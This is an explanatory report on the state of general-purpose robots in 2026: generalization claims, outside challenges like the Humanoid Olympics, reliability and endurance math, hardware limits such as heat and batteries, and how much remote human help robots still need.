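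Robots have also made progress on taking out the trash. As of February, no robot had removed a bag from an indoor bin. π0.7 can now take the bin out from under a sink, remove the bag, fit a new one and put the bin back. But in this test the robot only had to leave the old bag on the floor. Taking out the trash also requires closing the bag and carrying it to an outdoor bin, so the task's grade has not changed.

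S1 used a cup to water a plant, a small example of the flexibility that earlier plant-watering robots lacked. One of them poured water onto leaves and the floor. S1's kit assembly is relevant to assembling furniture, but the February task requires a piece, such as a dressing table, that is sturdy enough to use.

Figure's trial in 30 unfamiliar homes provides much firmer evidence on laundry and tidying than was available in February. It supports keeping the grade at "validated in lab" but not raising it, because this was a trial rather than a deployment and the robot failed at 44% of its chores. Few customers would keep a robot with that failure rate.

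### How new the "new" tasks are

Most of the results on new tasks depend on the developer's assurance that the task was absent from the training data, which outsiders cannot check because the data is private. Even the developer may not know whether a robot is improvising or repeating something it has practiced. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset contains so many scenes that a related skill could be in it under a different label, or as an incidental part of another task.

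To see how much π0.7 had already learned about air fryers, Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence searched its training data at length. They found two recordings from a home in which a robot handled an air fryer's basket, and further examples in DROID, an open dataset recorded with a different kind of arm. These looked quite unlike the test, and none showed a robot loading an air fryer with food. The model had probably also learned what an air fryer is from images and text on the web.

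The company also designed tests that a robot could not pass by repeating its usual behavior. In the training data, robots clearing a table always put dishes in one bin and trash in another. In one test, people told the robot to put the dishes in the trash bin and the trash in the dish bin. Earlier models struggled with this, but π0.7 followed the instruction much more often. In another test, people described objects in unusual ways, such as the one they would use to eat soup. The company excluded recordings of its own models' generalization tests from the training data, so that π0.7 could not learn from earlier attempts at the same tests.

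Shirt folding on the UR5e is probably the most convincing result, because Physical Intelligence knows which robots it used to record laundry folding, even though it cannot list every movement in its data.

Generalist AI fine-tuned GEN-1.5 to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. When staff gave the robot a dustpan instead, it used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. This surprised the company, which searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million scenes in its training data and found nothing very similar. However, such a search can miss scenes with incomplete descriptions, the problem that Ai and colleagues describe. Generalist says only that it did not deliberately add the ten tasks in its main test to the training data. Skild AI makes the stronger statement that S1 never trained on its test tasks, but does not explain how it checked.

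Ai and colleagues argue that it matters little in practice whether a task is strictly new. If a robot can combine familiar skills to do something useful, its owner does not have to record new demonstrations. This is a good answer for someone who wants a robot to use an air fryer, but it is less helpful for predicting how a robot will do in a trade with unusual tools and materials. Success there would depend on how much similar work is in the training data, which only the developer can check.

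### The Humanoid Olympics

People outside the companies can at least choose the tasks. In September 2025, Holson set 15 challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five categories: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip skills and wet work. He filmed himself doing the tasks and promised real medals to the winners. To win, a robot had to work autonomously and take no more than ten times as long as Holson had, and its maker had to provide an uncut video at normal speed.

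Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October, when its robot got through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. In late December, about three and a half months after Holson's announcement, Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten other tasks. A robot from Sunday Robotics rolled up a pair of socks.

Scientific American credited Physical Intelligence with 11 tasks, probably because its robot also peeled an orange. The company did not count that task because the robot used a metal tool, which the rules forbid.

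Physical Intelligence's average success rate of 52% leaves out partly finished tasks. With those included, its robots completed 72% of the work. Understanding AI reports that they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks, close to the limit that Holson set. The robots' earlier, broader training mattered a great deal. When Physical Intelligence gave the same task-specific training to an ordinary vision-language model that had not previously learned from robot data, the model never succeeded and completed only 9% of the work.

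The data for each challenge covered a narrow range of conditions. To learn to turn a sock inside out, the model trained on 176 successful examples, which took about eight hours to record. Holson told Scientific American that the same skill might fail with a different sock, on a different table or in different light, and that each step toward generality seems to take about ten times as much data. Fewer of the challenges now need separate training, since π0.7 can make the sandwich and get through the self-closing door without it. It is less clear how well it would do these tasks with different bread or a different door.

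In April 2026, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era had peeled the orange with its hands and no tool. The robot was also 25% faster than Physical Intelligence's at using a key and 30% faster at turning the sock. If the orange counts, only two of the original 15 tasks remain. One is to push through a self-closing door, which should be feasible, since a robot has already managed the harder version that opens toward it. The other is to hang up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fasten a button. Holson thought this would take 3 to 10 years, partly because the robot's hand has to be strong and nimble yet small enough to fit into the sleeve.

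By then Holson had already set a harder test, listing 15 more tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* in January 2026. They include catching an egg, hammering in a nail, putting a cover on a duvet and sorting a hand of cards without showing it to an opponent. Several require speed, which the first round did not. Others have many stages. To take out the trash, for example, the robot has to carry the bag through a door, down some steps and through a gate, then pull the outdoor bin to the curb.

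Understanding AI looked for announced solutions around the start of September 2026 and found none, so it appears that no one had completed any of these tasks by then. Robots completed most of the first list in under four months, so the second list is a much better measure of what they still cannot do. Making a bed may be the closest to being completed, since Figure's robots made beds in unfamiliar homes that September. A valid entry would also need an uncut video and a bed with two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows.

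### Independent tests

Physical Intelligence trained its robots specifically for the tasks that Holson had independently chosen. The company later tested π0.7 on new tasks without training it for them, but it chose those tasks itself. A better measure of generality would use tasks that outsiders choose and developers have not prepared for.

RoboArena comes close to this. *It Can Think* explains that developers find it harder to tune their models to the test because volunteers supply the tasks. But RoboArena only ranks programs against one another, so it cannot confirm or refute a company's claimed success rate of 60% or 80%.

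The available outside figure for robots' success at household tasks is much lower than the companies' own figures. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index, a yearly review of the field. Their success rate is therefore about 12%, compared with 56% in Figure's home trial and 60% to 80% for π0.7 on unfamiliar tasks.

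Progress may explain part of the difference, since the Index came out shortly before π0.7 and months before Figure's trial. The choice of tasks probably matters too. A company testing its own robot has little reason to include chores far beyond the robot's abilities, while a broad list of household tasks will contain many. Each company's figures are therefore best read as success rates on tasks it considered feasible. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that robots "struggle in unstructured environments", which would include most homes.

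Public competitions also test robots on tasks that their makers did not choose. The World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 included events in nine practical settings. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* lists household tasks, industrial work and emergency rescue among them. Robots ran 100 meters faster than any human at the games, but they did far worse in the practical events. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that they struggled with tasks such as hammering nails, which is also on Holson's second list.

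Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers these events the true test of whether humanoids are becoming useful. They require skills that a sprint barely tests, including seeing an object in difficult light, judging how hard to grip it and planning where to put it. He thinks the hardest part is noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next.

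More outside tests are coming. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a newsletter post from early 2026, describes plans with the US standards agency NIST for humanoid challenges at a conference in California on December 6–9, 2026. The startup Robocurve has released free testing software that works with 40 vision-language-action models, and is using it to build real-world benchmarks for several industries.

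## How reliably, how fast and for how long robots work

Whether a success rate is good enough depends on how many attempts a robot makes. Understanding AI reports that the Galbot robot in the Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse took about 40 seconds to move each box, which comes to about 90 boxes an hour. With a 98% success rate, it would fail 1.8 times an hour, and someone would have to stay close by all day. With 99.9%, it would fail about once every 11 hours. Galbot says its newer deployments are twice as fast. At the same success rate, they would fail twice as often per hour, so a faster robot has to be more reliable to need the same amount of attention.

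Failures matter even more when a task has many steps. The chance of completing n independent steps, each with a success rate of p, is

P(whole task) = pⁿ

For 50 steps at 98% each, this gives about 36%. At 99.9% each, it gives about 95%.

These figures assume that the robot gets one attempt at each step. If it can retry a failed step up to r times, the chance of getting through that step rises to

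P(step) = 1 − (1 − p)^(r+1)

A robot that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts without retries. With two retries per step, its chance of completing each step would be 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%, and it would finish the task about 95% of the time.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes the robot notices every failure. Suppose the same robot gets one retry per step. If it notices all its failures, it finishes the task 60% of the time, but if it notices only half, it finishes 6% of the time. Without retries, halving its error rate would raise its success rate only to about 8%. For long tasks, then, a developer can gain more by teaching a robot to notice and correct its mistakes than by reducing how often it makes them.

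Some mistakes also can't be corrected. A robot can pick up a dropped towel, but not a dropped egg, and Rivière and Denain point out that timing makes many cooking errors irreversible. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that during long operation, robot foundation models often get into states they can't recover from.

Even when a second attempt is possible, it may fail for the same reason as the first. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (*MEM*, 2026) tested this at Physical Intelligence by having robots pick up chopsticks from a table of unfamiliar height and open a fridge whose door might be hinged on either side. A model without memory receives much the same images after a failure as before it, so it tends to repeat the same movement. People stepped in after failures to demonstrate a correction, and the team trained one model with memory and one without on these recordings. The model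 with memory learned to change its grip or pull the other side of the door, and improved much more from the corrections than the model without.

### The best measured runs

Generalist AI's GEN-1 has some of the strongest results for a general model. It succeeded 99% of the time on all three test tasks, whereas the earlier GEN-0 ranged from 50% at servicing robot vacuums to 81% at folding boxes. Generalist AI also showed long runs without intervention, including 86 T-shirts, more than 200 boxes and more than 1,800 blocks. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would have a 42% chance of folding 86 shirts in a row without a failure, so the shirt run is consistent with that rate. The chance of packing 1,800 blocks without a failure would be about one in 70 million, so if the robot packed every block correctly, it must be far more than 99% reliable at that task. However, a run without intervention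 can include failures that nobody stepped in to fix.

GEN-1 is also fast. It folds a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0 each take about 34 seconds on identical boxes. It packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. The box times run from the first touch to the finished fold and exclude fetching the next box. A robot folding without pause at this speed, with a 99% success rate, would still fail on about three boxes an hour. Generalist chose these tasks itself. It acknowledges that other tasks it has tried do not reach 99%, and that some jobs would need a higher success rate or more speed.

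Dyna's 24-hour napkin run is slower but shows more about endurance. Two robot arms had to take a cloth napkin from a stack, fold it four times and place it in a bin (Pierce, 2025, *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*). Early coverage reported more than 700 napkins, but Pierce reports over 850, as do Rivière and Denain, with 99.4% success at 60% of human speed. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds, with about five failures over the day.

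Those five napkins did not stop the robot, which matters more than the exact percentage because a restaurant can refold a napkin, but a jammed robot produces nothing until someone frees it. Dyna told SiliconANGLE that many models make errors a few hours into a shift and then need a person to fix them. Its own robots have since run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries, according to heise online.

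Long hours can make up for a slow pace. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and argue that working 20 hours a day compensates for this, which is only partly true. In 20 hours, a robot three times slower than a person does about 6.7 hours' worth of human work, but one ten times slower does only two. A Dyna robot working for 16 hours at 60% of human speed would do 9.6 hours' worth, more than a normal shift. Speed matters less in a home, where the owner can go out while the robot folds the laundry.

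Companies have published longer runs since. In May 2026, Figure livestreamed its Figure 03 humanoids turning packages barcode-side down. The company planned an eight-hour shift but let it continue for 200 hours, in which three robots handled 249,560 packages, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. That is one every 2.9 seconds. In a separate ten-hour contest, a robot averaged 2.83 seconds per package and an intern 2.79. This is a large improvement on Figure's earlier hour-long video, in which a robot worked at about a quarter of a worker's speed.

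Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said there were no failures in the 200 hours, but robots dropped some packages and placed others badly on the belt, so this depends on what counts as a failure. Particle's *Figure AI Pushes Humanoid Robots to 40+ Hours in Livestreamed Warehouse Test* also describes how a robot that detected a problem in itself walked off for maintenance while another took over. The run is therefore good evidence that a group of robots can keep one station going, but weaker evidence of any single robot's reliability. It also took place at the company's headquarters, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, so engineers would have been close at hand.

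In June, AgiBot's robots spent six days loading tablets into testing equipment on a customer's production line at a factory in Nanchang. AgiBot (2026) reports more than 64 hours of operation and 64,828 tasks with 99.99% success. The robots worked from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., according to Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*. In a separate announcement, AgiBot (2026) puts the time lost to stoppages at under 4%, which could still be as much as 26 minutes in an 11-hour day. A success rate can be nearly perfect despite stoppages because it counts only the tasks a robot attempts.

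### Long shifts and long tasks

A robot that sorts packages for 200 hours repeats a three-second job about 240,000 times. A mistake with one package doesn't affect the next, and the robot doesn't have to keep track of earlier packages. Rebuilding an engine also takes hours, but it is a single job, and the mechanic has to remember which bolts are already tight. Robots are much further from doing long jobs like this. Even the two tasks that Holson labeled "long horizon" in his second list, taking out the trash and frying an egg, each take a person no more than five minutes.

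Many robot models act only on what the cameras show at that moment, because they cannot reread all the earlier sensor data every time they choose a movement. A robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day, according to Understanding AI. When Torne and colleagues had a robot without memory look for an object that someone had hidden in one of four drawers, it could only guess and was right 25% of the time.

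Their own system, MEM, keeps two kinds of memory. For recent events it stores images, initially six frames one second apart. The team extended this to as much as 54 seconds for some tasks. For everything earlier it keeps a short written summary, which the model rewrites as it works:

goal + current images + old summary → next instruction + new summary

goal + recent images + next instruction → movements

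For example, after the robot puts away a light green bowl, a dark blue one and a bright yellow one, the model may record only that three bowls are in the top right cabinet. It leaves out the colors because the rest of the task doesn't require them.

The team tested MEM on jobs of up to about 15 minutes. In one, the robot collected the ingredients and pans for a recipe in a kitchen that was new to it. In another, it cleaned up a kitchen, including wiping the counters, washing dishes with soap and putting food in the fridge. Performance dropped when the team removed either kind of memory. Without the images, the robot could lose track of how long it had been washing a plate and never stop. Without the summary, it lost its place in the recipe or left doors open. Each task or recipe had only ten runs, so chance alone could move a success rate by about 15 percentage points, but the robot clearly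 struggled without any memory.

A simpler written memory, a list of every instruction so far, also worked much worse than the summaries. People recording demonstrations rarely fail, so "pick up bowl" usually appears only once in the list during training. If a robot drops the bowl twice and tries again, its list contains that instruction three times, which rarely occurs in the training data. MEM leaves failed attempts out of the summary and keeps them only in the recent images, which help the robot try something different.

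Fifteen minutes is an advance on *MemER* (2025), an earlier system that handled tasks needing minutes of memory. Physical Intelligence had announced no successor to MEM by mid-October 2026, but Xiaomi has reported a longer run. Its household model can carry out more than 50 consecutive actions in three rooms over more than 30 minutes, according to Astera's *Робот Xiaomi отработал полную восьмичасовую смену на автозаводе* (2026). To finish 50 actions even half the time, a robot needs a success rate of about 98.6% per action, including any retries. The robot's completion rate would therefore be more informative than the length of its best run.

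Better memory would not remove this second limit. An hour-long job made up of 40-second steps has 90 steps. To complete nine out of ten such jobs, a robot must succeed at 99.88% of steps after retries. For an eight-hour job, it must succeed at 99.985%. Skild's S1 completed 66% of steps on unfamiliar tasks.

Developers disagree about who should solve long tasks. Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robotics companies should build skills lasting five to ten minutes, and he expects general-purpose AI companies to handle the planning. Alex Gajewski of the robotics lab Pantograph similarly argues in Hindustan Times that by the time robots can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, AI able to chain them together will already exist. Some companies work this way now. Rivière and Denain report that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models,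 and that Elon Musk has described xAI's Grok as the future coordinator of Tesla's Optimus robots.

*Understanding AI* doubts that planning and handling can be separated so cleanly, because people often learn something during one step that changes the rest of the plan. A mechanic who feels a bolt begin to strip stops and does something else. A language model that receives only the report "not yet tight" would tell the robot to keep turning.

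There is evidence for both views. The air fryer test, in which a second model coached π0.7 about as well as a person did, shows that a separate planner can work when a task divides neatly into steps. But MEM's robot needed its recent images to tell when a plate was clean, and a planner working from text alone would not have had them. Physical Intelligence says that as individual skills improve, combining them is increasingly the bottleneck. Language models will probably do much of the planning for chores and assembly from a known kit. Repair work, where the fault often becomes clear only once someone has taken the machine apart, will need a planner much more closely connected to what the robot's hands encounter.

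### Heat, batteries and wear

Robots may also have to stop working to cool down. The G1, one of the most common humanoids, made by the Chinese company Unitree, used to carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before it had to cool down for 30 minutes or even an hour. According to Understanding AI, Knuhtsen of SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that an improved version works for 5 to 15 minutes and then rests for 10. That is 20 to 36 minutes of work per hour.

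A legged robot's motors heat up even when it stands still, because they have to push to hold up its weight. Bending the knees increases the load. Researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system that lets a person steer a humanoid with their whole body. They found that the robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes, especially when it crouched. If the motors ran too long, the robot shut down and collapsed.

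On November 2, 2026, staff at a climbing competition on Mount Tai in China had to carry an overheated Unitree G1 down on a stretcher. The route had more than 3,100 steps, and nobody has publicly identified which part failed (de Boer, 2026, *A Humanoid Robot Got Carried Down a Mountain on a Stretcher*). Unitree builds its robots to be cheap, so they may overheat more easily than others. Lightning, a humanoid from the phone maker Honor, ran a half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds with liquid cooling that kept critical parts near 60°C (SA Instrumentation & Control, 2026, *Humanoid robots are moving faster*). Engineers can evidently prevent overheating in a racing robot, but doing so is harder in an inexpensive robot that also carries loads.

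Batteries limit robots to a few hours of work at a time. NTV's *İnsansı robot dokuz günde 560 kilometre yürüdü* (2026) reports that Figure claims five hours for the Figure 03's 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery, while heise online puts it at about four. The robot charges at 2 kilowatts, so a full charge takes at least 70 minutes. A robot that works for four hours and then charges is available less than 80% of the time, so a station that runs around the clock needs more than one robot. Swapping batteries is quicker and took teams at the half marathon about 10 seconds. A bigger battery extends working time less than proportionally, because the robot has to carry the extra weight.

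Wheeled robots use much less energy than legged ones because their motors don't have to support their weight. Rivière and Denain put operating time at 10 to 20 hours for wheeled robots and at most two hours for the best four-legged ones. The second figure now looks too low. RAIBO2, a four-legged robot from South Korea, completed a hilly marathon in 4 hours and 19 minutes on one charge, and its developers later reported a range of 67 kilometers on straight paths, according to Live Science's *South Korean 'robot dog' became first to run a marathon* (2026). But in an earlier attempt its battery ran out at 37 kilometers, which the developers blamed partly on frequent changes of pace, and a robot doing work changes pace constantly. Battery life doesn't limit an arm bolted to a bench, because it can plug into the wall.

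Short trials can miss faults caused by wear. After working in the field for a while, some of Agility Robotics' humanoids began to fall over whenever they crouched. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had flexed slightly with use, until crouching pulled a cable loose. Standing up pushed the cable back in, so an upright robot seemed fine. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps.

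Moving cables are a common weak point. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. In October 2026, Figure put a Figure 03 on a treadmill to look for weak parts. The robot took 1.5 million steps in 13 days, according to Newsbeast's *Το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ που περπάτησε 679 χιλιόμετρα σε 13 ημέρες*. At that rate, a leg cable that bends once every two steps would reach 20 million bends in just under a year. The robot covered 560 kilometers in the first nine days but only 119 in the next four, possibly because of pauses, repairs or a slower treadmill.

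The treadmill test was also easier than work because the robot drew its power through a cord and had nothing to carry, so its battery and hands got little wear. Hands matter most for useful work, but there is little public evidence of how long they last. After its previous model's pilot at BMW, Figure redesigned the wrist, removing some circuit boards and moving wires, which suggests these parts had caused trouble.

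Engineers usually summarize breakdowns as the mean time between failures, or MTBF, which is the total hours of operation divided by the number of failures. If failures strike at random, the chance of getting through t hours without one is

P(no failure) = e^(−t / MTBF)

Elite Robots (2026) gives a mean time between failures of 100,000 hours for the arm that Generalist used with GEN-1. In a factory with 100 such arms working nonstop, one would fail about every six weeks on average. The 100,000 hours is the manufacturer's own figure, and it applies to a fixed arm without legs or a battery.

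No humanoid maker appears to have published a comparable mean time between failures (MTBF), and the endurance runs are too short to establish one. Figure's three robots apparently took turns at the belt during its 200-hour run, since the pace matched that of one robot, so together they worked about 200 robot-hours. Even if no part failed, a robot with an MTBF of just 67 hours would have had a 5% chance of doing as well. To show with 95% confidence that a humanoid is as durable as Elite claims its arm is, a company would need about 300,000 robot-hours without a failure, or 100 robots working day and night for four months.

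## How much human help robots still need

A robot can keep a workstation running for days and still need people for part of the work. Someone may steer its arms from another building, free it when it gets stuck, bring it supplies or train it for the next task. Companies often count only some of this help when they calculate a robot's autonomy, so a robot with a high figure may still need a lot of human work.

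### Help that videos and headline figures leave out

A video rarely shows whether a person is steering the robot, because the operator can be anywhere. When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks in October 2024, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said nothing on stage about operators, according to SMARTmania. The robots did walk by themselves, but Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) cites people familiar with the matter who said that employees elsewhere oversaw many of the interactions with guests. At least one robot's voice announced, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous", according to Fortune (2025).

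A year later, Musk said Optimus's movements in a martial arts video were "AI, not tele-operated". This is consistent with the earlier event, since a robot may perform rehearsed kicks on its own but still need human help to serve drinks.

A robot's reported success rate can include tasks that a person finished remotely. If a robot packs 96 orders and a remote worker finishes another four, the customer receives 100 correct orders. Reported hours of operation can also include remote help. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but Rivière and Denain note that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

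People on site may do work that isn't counted as an intervention. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot, unloads heavy boxes from containers by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. In demonstrations of Zippy, a pair of cooking arms, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Rivière and Denain also suspect that many demonstrations rely on people putting the objects back after each attempt.

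The work engineers do to prepare a robot for a new task is even easier to overlook, because it happens before anyone starts counting human help. A robot may complete a shift alone after engineers have spent weeks preparing it.

### Autonomy in a warehouse and a laundromat

In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models in paid work. One of them, Ultra, packs online orders in customers' warehouses and released a continuous video of a robot running π0.6 for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. Ultra does not define this figure. If it is a share of time, remote staff were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If it is a share of orders, the time depends on how long each intervention took.

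Ultra's remote staff correct the model's mistakes so that customers still get the right order, and the corrections become training data. Ultra measured its own robot and chose which shift's results to publish.

The other company, Weave, folds customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Its remote specialists step in when a garment would otherwise not be presentable. Weave defines autonomy as a share of total time, and found it considerably higher with π0.6 than with π0.5.

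Weave also compared two versions of π0.6, both fine-tuned for its work. Physical Intelligence had included Weave's data in the pretraining of only one. That version needed 50% fewer interventions per full load of laundry, and had 42% fewer episodes in which the robot missed a grasp at least twice in a row. Including a customer's data in pretraining can therefore reduce the need for help more than fine-tuning alone does. However, the time specialists spend helping may fall by less than half, because the remaining mistakes are probably harder to fix.

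### How many robots one operator can cover

Suppose each robot needs help for a share h of its working time, and an operator can spend a share b of a shift giving help. A group of N robots then needs N × h operators' worth of attention, so one operator can cover at most

N = b / h

An operator needs breaks and some free time to respond to new requests. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies about their remote staff. His office put the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. At May Mobility, one of the seven, remote assistants actively work for 6 hours and 55 minutes of a 7-hour-45-minute shift. Breaks alone therefore limit b to about 0.89, and 0.7 is more practical.

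With b = 0.7, one person can cover at most about 9 robots at 92% autonomy (0.7 ÷ 0.08) and about 19 at 96.4% (0.7 ÷ 0.036). An increase of 4.4 percentage points in autonomy therefore more than doubles the maximum.

An operator can cover fewer robots when switching between them is slow. A robot with 96.4% autonomy needs 130 seconds of help an hour. If this consists of ten requests of 13 seconds each, and the operator needs another 10 seconds each time to understand the scene, the total is 230 seconds. The operator can then cover only about 11 robots.

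Some requests also overlap. If 19 robots need help at random moments, two or more will need it at once about 15% of the time, and a single operator will have to keep some of them waiting. Sharing operators reduces this problem. If ten operators share 190 robots, the robots that need help outnumber the operators about 8% of the time.

Sharing human helpers among robots works much less well when the robots' problems have a common cause. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day. The cars can treat these as four-way stops, but some sent requests for a person to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the surge in requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three of the cars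 obstructed emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, points out that some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A warehouse could have a similar problem if its robots all ran on the same model and began to fail at the same step after a change in packaging.

### Actual ratios

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, though some would have been parked or charging. Each hour of an assistant's time supported about 34 rides.

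Robotaxis can reach this ratio partly because they need only advice. Waymo's reply to the senator explains that an assistant might suggest a path around an obstacle, which usually takes seconds, and then returns to a shared pool. Tesla's assistants can also drive a car directly, but only as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles an hour. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that even advice may count as driving, in which case the car is arguably not fully autonomous while it waits for an answer. Advice can also affect safety. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

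All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Motional did report that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to 6%. This shows that its cars got better at handling these obstacles relative to other problems, but the total number of requests could have gone up or down.

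Robots that handle objects usually need more from people than advice. Robots from Telexistence, a Tokyo startup, restock shelves from the back rooms of more than 300 convenience stores. When a robot drops a can, a worker in Manila may put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to recover it, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. About 60 workers monitor the robots and intervene about 4% of the time, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, which summarizes reporting by Rest of World.

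Staffing one position around the clock takes about four workers, so around 15 of the 60 are probably on duty at once. If each store has one robot, each worker on duty covers about 20 robots, close to the maximum of 17.5 that the formula gives for h = 0.04. Aruco, a French-language site, reports up to 50 robots per operator. If the 4% is a share of time, 50 robots would need the full attention of two people, so one operator could plausibly cover 50 only if the 4% refers to failed attempts and most rescues are quick.

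Distance also matters more when a person steers a robot than when they advise it. Waymo's signals typically take 150 milliseconds to travel one way to its American centers and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The half-second round trip to a center abroad is acceptable for advice, but someone closing a gripper on an egg would see the result too late.

General AI models could eventually do some of this supervision. Anthropic, an AI developer, tested them as supervisors of vision-language-action models and found that newer ones are better at recognizing when a movement will fail. The best supervisors now help with tasks the robot model can't do alone, but overall the supervised system still does worse than the robot model by itself. An AI supervisor is therefore not yet a good replacement for the operator.

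### Home robots with a person on call

1X's home robot, NEO, has an Expert Mode that lets its owner book sessions with a remote operator. When 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025, it promised to ship the first robots to homes in 2026. The tasks NEO was supposed to do from the first day included opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights, according to The Robot Report. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reported that chief executive Bernt Børnich predicted NEO would do most tasks autonomously later in 2026, though not very well at first.

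By May 2026, 1X was producing robots at a new factory in California and planned to make its first private deliveries by the end of the year (heise online, *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*). On November 3, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as "upcoming". 1X employees had begun using detached NEO heads at home to control televisions and other devices, a use that requires none of the skills needed for chores. Børnich's prediction about autonomy was therefore still untested in customers' homes.

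The first NEO customers will get a limited product. Cooking will be blocked at first, according to SMARTmania, and families with young children cannot join this year's home tests, Understanding AI reports. 1X has not said which functions will be fully autonomous at launch, according to OODAloop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably cannot handle a task lasting more than 30 seconds on its own.

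If that is right, 1X will need many operators, because one person controls one robot during a booked session. Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per person therefore can't be used to estimate staffing for this kind of service. Suppose each owner books two hours a week, and an operator can spend 28 hours of a 40-hour week in sessions. Each operator could then serve 14 homes, and 10,000 homes would need about 700 operators.

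The operator also sees the home through cameras at about an adult's eye level and can hear what people say. 1X promises that its operators are employees in the United States who can connect only at a time the owner has booked and after the owner approves the connection. It also says that lights on NEO's head change color while someone is in control, that the software blurs people, and that the owner can mark rooms the robot must not enter.

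These protections leave gaps and limit what the robot can do. Blurring faces does not hide a letter on the table, and a robot that may not enter the bathroom cannot clean it. A robot with cameras also stays in the house, where someone might hack it. Defenders of the robots compare them to the cleaners and plumbers people already let into their homes, but those workers leave at the end of the visit.

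Børnich describes a kind of social contract in which early buyers provide data from their homes so the robot can improve. Sharing is optional, and 1X says NEO will work without it. But if many owners refuse, the robot will improve more slowly and 1X will need its operators for longer.

### A temporary bridge or a new kind of offshore work

1X sees teleoperation as a way to collect data until robots can work without it. Embodied AI, a Swiss company, has a similar plan for factories. A human operator controls its AIR robot at the start of each job, and the robot learns from the recordings until it can do the task itself, "typically within a month", according to Embodied AI (2026). Manufacturers are still testing AIR, so the one-month figure is only the company's expectation. The operator remains available afterwards for unfamiliar situations.

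Others see remote operation as a lasting business. An article in The Robot Report advises 1X to offer NEO as a platform for "remote maids", who could work in homes, hotels and elder care from miles away. Telexistence already offers a similar service in Japan, which is short of workers and cautious about immigration. The company's operators in Manila earn $250 to $315 a month. At those wages, a company has less reason to pay engineers to eliminate the last few human interventions.

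The Manila workers are also training the AI meant to replace them, so the same job can fit both descriptions. Whether it disappears depends on how fast the number of robots grows compared with how fast their need for help falls:

operators on duty = number of robots × h / b

A company with 300 robots that each need help 4% of the time needs about 17 operators on duty. With 3,000 robots that each need help 1% of the time, it needs about 43, more than twice as many, even though each robot needs a quarter as much help.

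Full-time steering will probably become rare for routine jobs, because it saves no human hours and recordings of it help robots learn those jobs. Remote rescue is likely to last much longer, because the remaining problems are varied and each is too rare to provide much training data. Telexistence's robots still needed regular help in 2025, even though they do a narrow job and had been in stores since 2022.

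### How much setup each new task takes

Developers have reduced setup work faster than they have reduced supervision. In late 2025, the usual way to teach a robot a task was for someone to steer it through the task hundreds of times, as Holson explained to Scientific American. Some newer models need far less:

| System | New or improved task | What people had to provide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
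| π∗0.6, November 2025 | Building boxes | About 1,900 supervised practice attempts, as well as demonstrations | Throughput doubled |
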